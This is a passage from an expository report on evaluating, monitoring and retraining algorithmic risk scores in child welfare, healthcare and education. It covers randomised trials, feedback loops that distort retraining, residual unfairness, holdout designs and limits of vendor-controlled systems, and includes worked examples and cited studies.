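A randomised trial avoids most of the assumptions behind these estimates. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a trial in a large Colorado county, where teams of social workers decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. For about half of the families, chosen at random, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child would go into foster care within two years. For the other families, they decided without the score. The trial ran for 17 months and included 4,681 children. The teams recorded the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it, and they were free to ignore it.

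Grimon and Mills measured harm with statewide hospital records. Access to the score reduced injury-related admissions by 21%, with a 90% confidence interval from about 2% to 39%. An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The researchers had specified the six kinds of visit in advance, but not the index. The total number of investigations did not change, and the teams did not investigate more of the children with high scores. The teams seem to have made better choices about which children to investigate by combining the score with details of the current allegation.

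The results by group are encouraging but imprecise. Without the score, harm was higher among Black, Hispanic and low-income children and among girls. With it, the estimated differences between each of these groups and other children shrank by 50% to 80%, but none of the reductions was statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper reported that the reductions were jointly highly significant because of a software error. Grimon and Mills also calculated how plausible different effects were, assuming that the score could change a disparity by up to 200% in either direction, and could mostly rule out that it widened disparities by ethnicity, sex or income.

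The researchers are more cautious about race, because the trial included only 170 Black children. Among children with below-median scores, teams without access investigated Black children at a rate 60 percentage points higher than other children. With access, the rates were similar. But some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 Black children, so a different decision about one child could change a rate by more than 4 points. The researchers detected no increase in harm among the low-scoring Black children, but there were too few of them to rule one out.

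*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a similar trial with 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw the score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave more of them services. Later maltreatment referrals fell, and the researchers found no evidence that racial disparities widened in either decisions or outcomes. The fall in referrals may partly reflect the placements themselves, since a child in foster care no longer lives in the home that prompted the first report.

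Allegheny County has many more Black families in its system, but the evidence there is not from a trial. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) compares referrals before and after the county introduced a risk score in 2016. Before then, the county was 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a referral if it involved a Black child rather than a white one, and 6 points more likely when the risk scores were the same. The tool narrowed the overall gap by 3.3 points. It also narrowed the gap in removals from home within three months by about 1.7 points, or roughly half.

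Another change in the same period could have affected Black and white families differently. To check for this in removals, Rittenhouse and colleagues used a comparison with referrals that the law requires the county to investigate regardless of the score, and found similar results. A narrower gap can still leave children worse off, for example if the county starts to overlook Black children who need protection. The researchers report that false positive and false negative rates fell for both races, which is evidence against such harm, but they defined errors by whether the county later removed the child. Since removal is the county's own decision, lower error rates don't establish that children were safer.

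Evidence by group is more limited for pretrial detention decisions. As Grimon and Mills point out, the experiment by Imai and colleagues mentioned earlier involved only one judge, who received a risk assessment in some cases and not others. It therefore cannot show how judges in general would treat each group.

### What a trial must measure

To distinguish a real worsening from a composition effect, researchers must decide before the trial starts whom to count, and then follow all of them, including people whose cases close early. This is necessary because the rate among the remaining cases can rise whether or not the programme works.

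The remaining cases can also be informative if the agency recorded everyone's risk beforehand. In the earlier example, a programme took in the 300 lowest-risk people from a group of 1,000. The rate of bad outcomes among the rest was 35.7%, against 28% in an identical group without the programme. In a trial, the analyst could leave the 300 lowest-risk people out of the control group too. That would raise the control group's rate to 35.7%, so composition would explain the whole difference. If the programme group's rate were still higher, the excess would be real harm to people outside the programme, perhaps because staff had less time for them. This check works only if the records identify which members of the control group would have entered the programme.

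People also need to stay in the group the trial first assigned them to. In Colorado, families kept their assignment if someone reported them again. Another trial of a similar tool assigned access by team and day, so families with repeated reports were more likely to get it eventually, which made the comparison less clear.

The outcome should come from a source that the agency's decisions don't affect. In Colorado, new referrals fell by only 5%, which was not statistically significant. Referrals from the police fell by 12.5% and those from schools rose by 7.6%, though either change could be due to chance. Grimon and Mills conclude that referrals are a noisy measure of harm because they depend on who is in contact with the family. This also weakens the Allegheny studies that use a new referral as the outcome. Hospital visits have a similar problem if an investigation makes parents more or less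 willing to seek care, but access to the score did not significantly change the total number of visits.

If a programme might take staff time from unflagged people, researchers should randomise whole schools or offices and measure outcomes for everyone in them. When the same staff handle the treatment and control groups, the control group may get less attention, which can make the programme look better than it is. Grimon and Mills checked whether control families did worse on days when more of the other families had scores. They found no sign of this, but their confidence intervals were wide. For medical models, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving a random selection of caregivers access to the model and comparing the outcomes of all their patients with those of other caregivers' patients. A trial that also varied whether staff saw the label and whether extra help was available could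 separate the effect of the label from the effect of the help.

Finally, a trial needs enough people in each group. If a group makes up a share p of the sample, and outcomes vary equally within each group, then

standard error of the difference between two groups' treatment effects = standard error of the overall effect / √(p × (1 − p)).

With two groups of equal size, the standard error of the difference in effect between them is twice that of the overall effect, so measuring the difference as precisely takes four times the sample. Black children were 3.6% of the Colorado sample, which makes the standard error 5.4 times as large. Measuring the racial difference with the same precision as the overall effect would have taken about 135,000 children. A trial in a county like Allegheny, where more than half of referrals involve a Black child, would need about a seventh as many.

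## Monitoring and retraining after deployment

A trial shows how well an intervention worked while the trial ran. Afterwards the population, the staff and the model keep changing, so the agency must keep checking its system. Those checks depend on the records it kept at the time.

### What to record

For everyone the model scores, flagged or not, the agency should save the score staff saw when they made their decision, along with the model version and threshold in use at the time. Suppose a pupil has a risk score of 72% in September, gets a tutor in October and passes in June, by which time the system has replaced that score with one of 20%. An auditor who sees only the new score would count it as a correct low-risk prediction. Thresholds can also change. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025), which extends the regression discontinuity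 design to models that change during a study, gives the example of a patient with a 12% risk, who would get treatment while the threshold is 10% but not after it rises to 15%. An analyst without the old thresholds might mistake this difference in treatment for bias.

The agency should also record what help each person received, when it began and why staff gave it. The Ontario college that McConvey and colleagues studied had run early-warning tools and support programmes for years without recording which students got help, so some outcomes in its data reflect help that nobody can now trace.

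The agency needs detailed outcomes for everyone who entered, including people whose cases closed early. The college counts leaving for lack of money, transferring elsewhere and failing courses as the same bad outcome, although tutoring is unlikely to prevent a transfer. The model can also affect how staff record outcomes. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, point out that a hospital may be more likely to readmit an emergency patient whom a model has scored as high-risk for readmission. Clinicians may also run the model only on difficult cases, so the record should show whom they never scored.

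### Monitoring a model that triggers treatment

Some hospitals use an alert that estimates a patient's risk of septic shock under standard care, and a high score prompts doctors to give antibiotics. In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) use this example to ask whether a hospital can monitor such a model using only the patients who got no extra treatment. Overall accuracy among these patients is misleading, because most of them are low-risk and the mix changes as doctors' trust in the alert changes. The researchers instead track whether the scores stay calibrated for untreated patients.

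This works if either of two conditions holds. The first is the assumption, described earlier, that the records contain every reason for treatment that is related to the untreated outcome. The second is that any unrecorded reasons doctors act on distort the figures by a constant amount. Suppose patients with a score of 60% have a true risk of 60%, but doctors treat the ones who look sickest, so the untreated ones have a risk of 50%. If the true risk rises to 70% and the untreated patients' risk to 60%, the hospital will see the correct increase of 10 points, although both of its figures are 10 points too low.

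The method detects changes with a cumulative sum, which adds up the differences between outcomes and predictions and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. If the model predicts 60% and the true risk is 70%, each patient adds 0.1 on average. After 10 patients, the total is about 1, which could easily be chance. After 100 patients, it is about 10, roughly twice the typical random variation.

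Trust in a model can make its failures harder to detect. In simulations where risk rose most among the highest-risk patients, alarms came much later if doctors treated nearly everyone with a score above 50%, because few of the affected patients went untreated. Trust made little difference when the change also affected low-risk patients. If an agency nearly always helps the flagged members of a protected group, it would have few untreated cases in which to notice that the model had stopped working for them.

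Feng and colleagues also tried the method on 2,434 surgical patients, using a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after an operation. They simulated monitoring from December 2019. The running total began to climb in May 2020, and the alarm came late that year. The hospital had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, the pandemic had changed who was having surgery, and the virus may have affected patients' health. The alarm could not show which of these was responsible, so someone had to investigate.

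The readmission study by Feng and colleagues compares several things a hospital might monitor. A model predicts unplanned readmission within 30 days, and clinicians decide whether to book a follow-up appointment. The table shows the assumptions each method requires when the hospital assigns some follow-up at random and when it leaves the choice to clinicians.

| What the hospital tracks | Follow-up partly random | Clinicians choose |
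|---|---|---|
| Average predictive values | Every kind of patient has some chance of either option | The same, and the records contain every reason for the choice that is related to readmission |
| Predictive values in each chosen subgroup | As above | As above |
| Overconfident scores in any subgroup | No assumption about who gets follow-up | The records contain every reason for the choice that is related to readmission |

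When clinicians choose, both methods based on predictive values also need a preliminary study of how the clinicians choose. A score is "overconfident" if it is below 50% and too low, or above 50% and too high.

In the simulations, risk suddenly rose by 10 or 20 percentage points, sometimes for everyone and sometimes for a subgroup. A chart that ignored the effect of follow-up was the fastest to raise an alarm when everyone's risk changed, partly because the positive predictive value had already dropped when clinicians began using the model. In other cases it was among the slowest. Of the methods that allowed for follow-up, tracking overconfident scores consistently detected changes best. Randomising follow-up helped only when the change affected patients who got it. It slowed detection when the change affected patients without follow-up, because it reduced their number.

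Tracking overconfidence without randomising is a sensible default for this hospital and the strictest of the three methods on fairness. But a very small subgroup may trigger an alarm, as may a model that was badly calibrated from the start. The method would also miss a group with scores of 60% and a true risk of 80%, because those scores are not overconfident.

### When a gap justifies action

An agency that monitors many groups will keep finding gaps, and some of them will be noise. Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?*, propose a rule for recommending whether to correct the model, collect more data, keep monitoring or do nothing. The recommendation depends on the size of the gap, the probability that the true gap exceeds a size worth acting on, the width of the confidence interval and the number of people in the smaller group who had the outcome. A large but uncertain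 gap usually leads to more data collection.

In simulations, acting on the observed gap alone produced false alarms in 37% of cases where no action was needed and missed 16% of the real problems. The new rule cut these figures to 3.7% and 4.8%. It did worst when real bias was very rare, because the calibrated version waited too long, and its average loss was 54.5% higher than the best rule's for that setting.

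The rule was also applied to 38 audits of standard test datasets. Acting on the gap alone would have meant correcting the model in 32 of them. For those 32, the new rule recommended correction in only 8, more data in 20 and monitoring in 4. Nobody knows the right answer for these audits, so the result shows that the rule is more cautious but doesn't establish whether it is more accurate.

An agency can also get a statistically strong result while measuring the wrong thing. In the earlier two-group example, help alone created a 30-point gap in observed true positive rates, with a 95% confidence interval of about 18 to 42 points. More data would narrow that interval, but the gap would still come only from the help. Fan and Wang acknowledge that their study does not capture feedback effects. An agency should therefore apply a rule like theirs to estimates of untreated outcomes, whose wider confidence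 intervals will more often lead it to wait. It should also decide beforehand how long to wait, because if the gap is real, members of the group are going without help while it waits.

### How retraining can take help away

In the same example, the 240 flagged people in group B had a 66.7% risk of the bad outcome before any help, and help reduced it to 16.7%. Suppose the agency flags anyone with a risk above 30%, retrains the model each year on that year's records, and sees the same mix of people each time.

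| Year | Help for the 240 people | Bad outcomes in group B | Their risk in that year's records | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 200 | 66.7% | Flags them |
| 2 | All | 80 | 16.7% | Does not flag them |
| 3 | None | 200 | 66.7% | Flags them |
| 4 | All | 80 | 16.7% | Does not flag them |

In year 3 the group loses its help and the 120 prevented bad outcomes return. A routine test on the year 2 records would not have warned the agency, because the retrained model's score of 16.7% matches those records exactly, while the old model's 66.7% seems 50 points too high.

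This requires a model that can tell the groups apart, either by group membership or by something related to it, such as a postcode. Otherwise, it would average the risk of the helped people in group B with that of the unhelped people in group A and get 41.7%, which is still above the threshold. But if the agency helped both groups, the risk in both would drop to 16.7% and both would lose their help. Training on all past years instead of only the latest just delays the problem. After three years of help, the average risk in the records would be 29.2%.

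Retraining can also converge on a score that understates people's untreated risk. Suppose the agency helps a share of these people equal to their score, so that a score of 40% means that 40% of them get help. Their risk is then 66.7% minus half the score, which equals the score itself at 44.4%. A model that gives them this score would be perfectly calibrated, and further retraining would not change it. Yet only 44% of these people would get help, when their untreated risk justifies helping 67%.

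*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "naive updating" for refitting a model without accounting for the interventions its predictions prompted. The main example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin makes less likely. Doctors prescribe aspirin to women with high scores, so engineers who refit the score to later births would underestimate the risk for those women. Without retraining, the score would also become less accurate, because the real risks change as the population does.

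### Training on the cases that earlier decisions left

Engineers who retrain a model without accounting for interventions misread the outcomes of people who got help. They can also introduce errors by training on records that leave out some people, such as loan applicants a bank refused or families a county never investigated.

Suppose two groups each have 100 families in which a child will come to harm. The signs are obvious in 50 of them and faint in the other 50. The county investigated all 100 families in group A. In group B it investigated the 50 with obvious signs but only 10 of those with faint ones. For simplicity, suppose the investigations changed nothing. Engineers now adjust the model until it catches 83% of the recorded cases in each group. In group A it must flag every family with obvious signs and two-thirds of those with faint signs. In group B it only needs to flag the families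 with obvious signs, because they account for 50 of the 60 recorded cases. When the county uses the model on all families, the model catches 83 of the 100 cases in group A but only 50 of the 100 in group B.

Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, call this residual unfairness. If a model has equal true positive rates in the records, then

gap in the whole population = (A's rate in the population − A's rate in the records) − (B's rate in the population − B's rate in the records).

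Here that is 0 − (50% − 83%), or 33 points. The adjustment fails if past decisions filtered the two groups differently. If the filtering had shifted both groups' rates by the same amount, no gap would remain. Kallus and Zhou prove that, under certain conditions on the scores, the group that past decisions gave less benefit of the doubt loses.

The study tested its argument on records of New York's stop-and-frisk policy, under which police stopped and searched people they considered suspicious. It trained a model to predict whether a search would find a weapon, then adjusted the model for fairness in two ways. Under equal opportunity, the model wrongly targeted 11% of the innocent people in every racial group in the stop records. Under equalized odds, it wrongly targeted 14% of innocent people and missed 20% of those with weapons. The study then reweighted the records to match the city's population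 by race and police precinct.

| Group | Innocent people targeted, equal opportunity | Innocent people targeted, equalized odds | People with weapons missed, equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 14% | 17% | 15% |
| Black Hispanic | 15% | 19% | 15% |
| White Hispanic | 20% | 22% | 12% |
| Other | 16% | 17% | 18% |
| White | 11% | 15% | 22% |

Both versions treated racial groups equally in the stop records, but across the city's population they disadvantaged every group except white people. The sizes of these disparities are rough because the estimates assume that, within each precinct and racial group, the people police stopped resemble everyone else, even in the behaviour officers gave as their reason for the stop. That assumption is hard to believe, so the figures are not a forecast of how many innocent New Yorkers the model would target. They do show that changing only the mix of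 race and precinct is enough to undo the fairness adjustment.

### Reweighting, predicting untreated outcomes and holding people out

Reweighting can correct the records in the child-welfare example. If each of the 10 recorded families with faint signs in group B counts five times, the records again represent 100 cases, and the model has to flag two-thirds of the families with faint signs in that group too. To reweight this way, the county needs to know how common such families are in the whole population, and it must have investigated at least a few of them.

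When the problem is that help changes outcomes, the agency can train the model to predict untreated outcomes, using data from people who went without help, and check it with the doubly robust estimator described earlier. The agency doesn't have to withhold help from anyone else, but it needs good records and some flagged people who went without help. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025) note in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* that many organisations have no such people because they use a fixed rule to help everyone they flag. For example, a hospital may telephone every discharged patient whose readmission index is above 10.

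The remaining option is for the agency to hold out a small random group, which it must choose in advance. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose calculating no scores for these people, letting staff treat them as they would without the model, and retraining only on their outcomes. Training on people who were scored but not treated is not enough, because staff had reasons for not treating them.

In the two-group example, suppose the agency withholds help from a random 10% of group B. About 24 of these people would otherwise have been flagged, and about 12 will have a bad outcome that help would have prevented. The agency would estimate the untreated risk of flagged people at around 67% (95% confidence interval 48% to 86%), well above the 30% threshold, so it would keep helping the group. By comparison, naive retraining leads to 120 additional bad outcomes every second year, or an average of 60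 a year.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that it is often unethical not to have a holdout, because a holdout confines the harm to the people in it, whereas a biased score affects everyone. They prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the total harm with a well-chosen holdout grows with the population to the power of two-thirds. With eight times as many people, the total harm is about four times as large, so the harm per person halves. The harm from a score that stays biased grows in proportion to the population.

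This argument is based on total harm across people, and someone in the holdout could fairly object that others get the benefit. The objection is weakest when help is scarce. If an agency has 200 places for 240 flagged people, 40 will go without anyway, and choosing them by lot doesn't reduce the number helped. The objection is much stronger when help is plentiful and known to prevent serious harm. Withholding the score instead of the help is easier to defend, because a doctor can still prescribe aspirin on other grounds. But the records then show risk under ordinary care, so if doctors already treat one group more readily, that group will look safer than it would be untreated.

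Estimating untreated risk with the same precision means withholding help from a larger share of flagged people in a small group than in a large one. A sample of 24 is a tenth of the flagged people in a group of 1,000, but all of them in a group of 100 with the same mix of risks. An agency could spread the withholding over several years or borrow information from other groups, but the answer would be slower or less certain.

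Using the data more efficiently also reduces the number of people who must go without the intervention. Chen and colleagues analysed a trial at the University of Michigan's medical centre, which randomly assigned 1,518 discharged patients to receive a follow-up call or not. Pausing all calls would also have provided outcomes for untreated patients, but the hospital might have had to furlough the team that makes the calls. The ethics board classed the trial as quality improvement and waived consent, because the hospital was randomising a service it already ran.

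Chen and colleagues aimed, in part, to test whether a new risk model predicted readmission better than the hospital's existing index. The usual analysis discards everyone who got a call, but theirs includes those patients using two methods and averages the results. One method weights each patient who got a call by their estimated risk without it, and the other corrects the observed outcomes for the call's estimated effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting the new model's advantage, the usual analysis needed more than 1,000 patients, while theirs needed 200. This gain depends on good estimates of risk and of the call's effect, and the study compared overall AUC, not error rates by group.

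### Systems that a vendor controls

Many public bodies buy their models and cannot retrain them or see how they work. McConvey and colleagues asked what such a buyer can achieve by adjusting only the output. They could not experiment on a college's own system, so they built a replica and treated it as closed. They tested six methods, one of which also used the college's student data to build a substitute model. The table gives the results by residency for 42,138 test records. A missed student is one whom the model did not flag and who did not finish the programme on time.

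| Adjustment | Domestic flagged | International flagged | Domestic missed | International missed | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 8% | 44% | 56% | – |
| One tuned threshold for everyone | 21% | 8% | 50% | 56% | 942 |
| Separate recalibration for each group | 24% | 8% | 44% | 56% | 0 |
| Relabelling borderline students | 29% | 8% | 38% | 58% | 1,141 |
| Reversing predictions with high bias scores | 24% | 9% | 44% | 55% | 76 |
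| Replacing predictions that seem to depend on group | 24% | 4% | 44% | 77% | 706 |
| Thresholds aimed at flagging half of each group | 53% | 56% | 16% | 9% | 15,485 |

Only the last method greatly reduced the number of missed students, and it flagged more than half of all students to do so. With 15 advisors and 3,000 new students, each advisor would have about 100 students to contact in the first weeks of term.

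Replacing predictions that seemed to depend on group raised the share of struggling international students whom the model missed from 56% to 77%. This method, one of the two that relied on group size, gave 706 international students a more favourable prediction, which in this system means that no advisor calls them.

The adjustment for gender shows what McConvey and colleagues call "fairness theatre", in which a fairness measure improves while students lose out. Before the adjustment, the model needlessly flagged 3.4% of successful women and 6.9% of successful men. The adjustment reversed predictions with high bias scores, which cut these figures to 0.2% and 0.5% and nearly closed the gap. But the model then missed 84% of struggling women, up from 56%, and 73% of struggling men, up from 41%.

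The exact figures describe the replica, and nobody could check whether its predictions match the vendor's. The outcomes also include the effects of help that wasn't traced, so some students whom the model seems to have flagged needlessly may have succeeded because an advisor called. Regardless of these details, a correction can go to the wrong group if its designer misjudges who is disadvantaged.

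McConvey and colleagues recommend contracts that require vendors to disclose their training data and design decisions, provide regular audits and allow retraining. Even without these terms, a college still controls who gets help. It can save each score as it arrives, record who gets an advisor and assign some of the scarce advising places by lottery. It could then estimate how students would do without an advisor and test the vendor's flags without seeing inside the model.

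### Reading a widening gap

The checks below assume the agency has kept the records described at the start of this section. Several causes can operate at once, so finding one does not rule out the others.

| Symptom | Possible causes | Check that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes get worse among one group's remaining cases | Help removed the lower-risk cases, or people are doing worse | Count outcomes among everyone who entered, then compare remaining cases with the same earlier risk |
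| One group's positive predictive value falls | Help is working, or the model has got worse | Look at outcomes among flagged people who went without help by lot |
| One group's true positive rate falls | Help prevented bad outcomes among flagged people, or the model now misses more people in need | Estimate the rate from untreated outcomes |
| One group's flag rate falls after retraining | The group's risk fell, or the new model learned the effect of help | Compare the old and new scores with outcomes in a random holdout |
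| The outcome gap widens | One group gets less help, the help works less well for it, or its untreated risk rose | Compare help received at equal risk, the treatment effect in each group, and untreated outcomes over time |
| A model's accuracy for a group improves while the group's outcomes get worse | The intervention is harming flagged people, or untreated risk has risen | Compare people randomly assigned to get the intervention or not |
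| Error rates are equal in the records but unequal in use | The records leave out people whom earlier decisions screened out, or the population has changed | Compare the records with the whole population, now and when the records began, and reweight |
| A small group's gap changes sharply from one audit to the next | Chance, or a real change | Check the confidence interval and the number of bad outcomes, then repeat the audit on new data |
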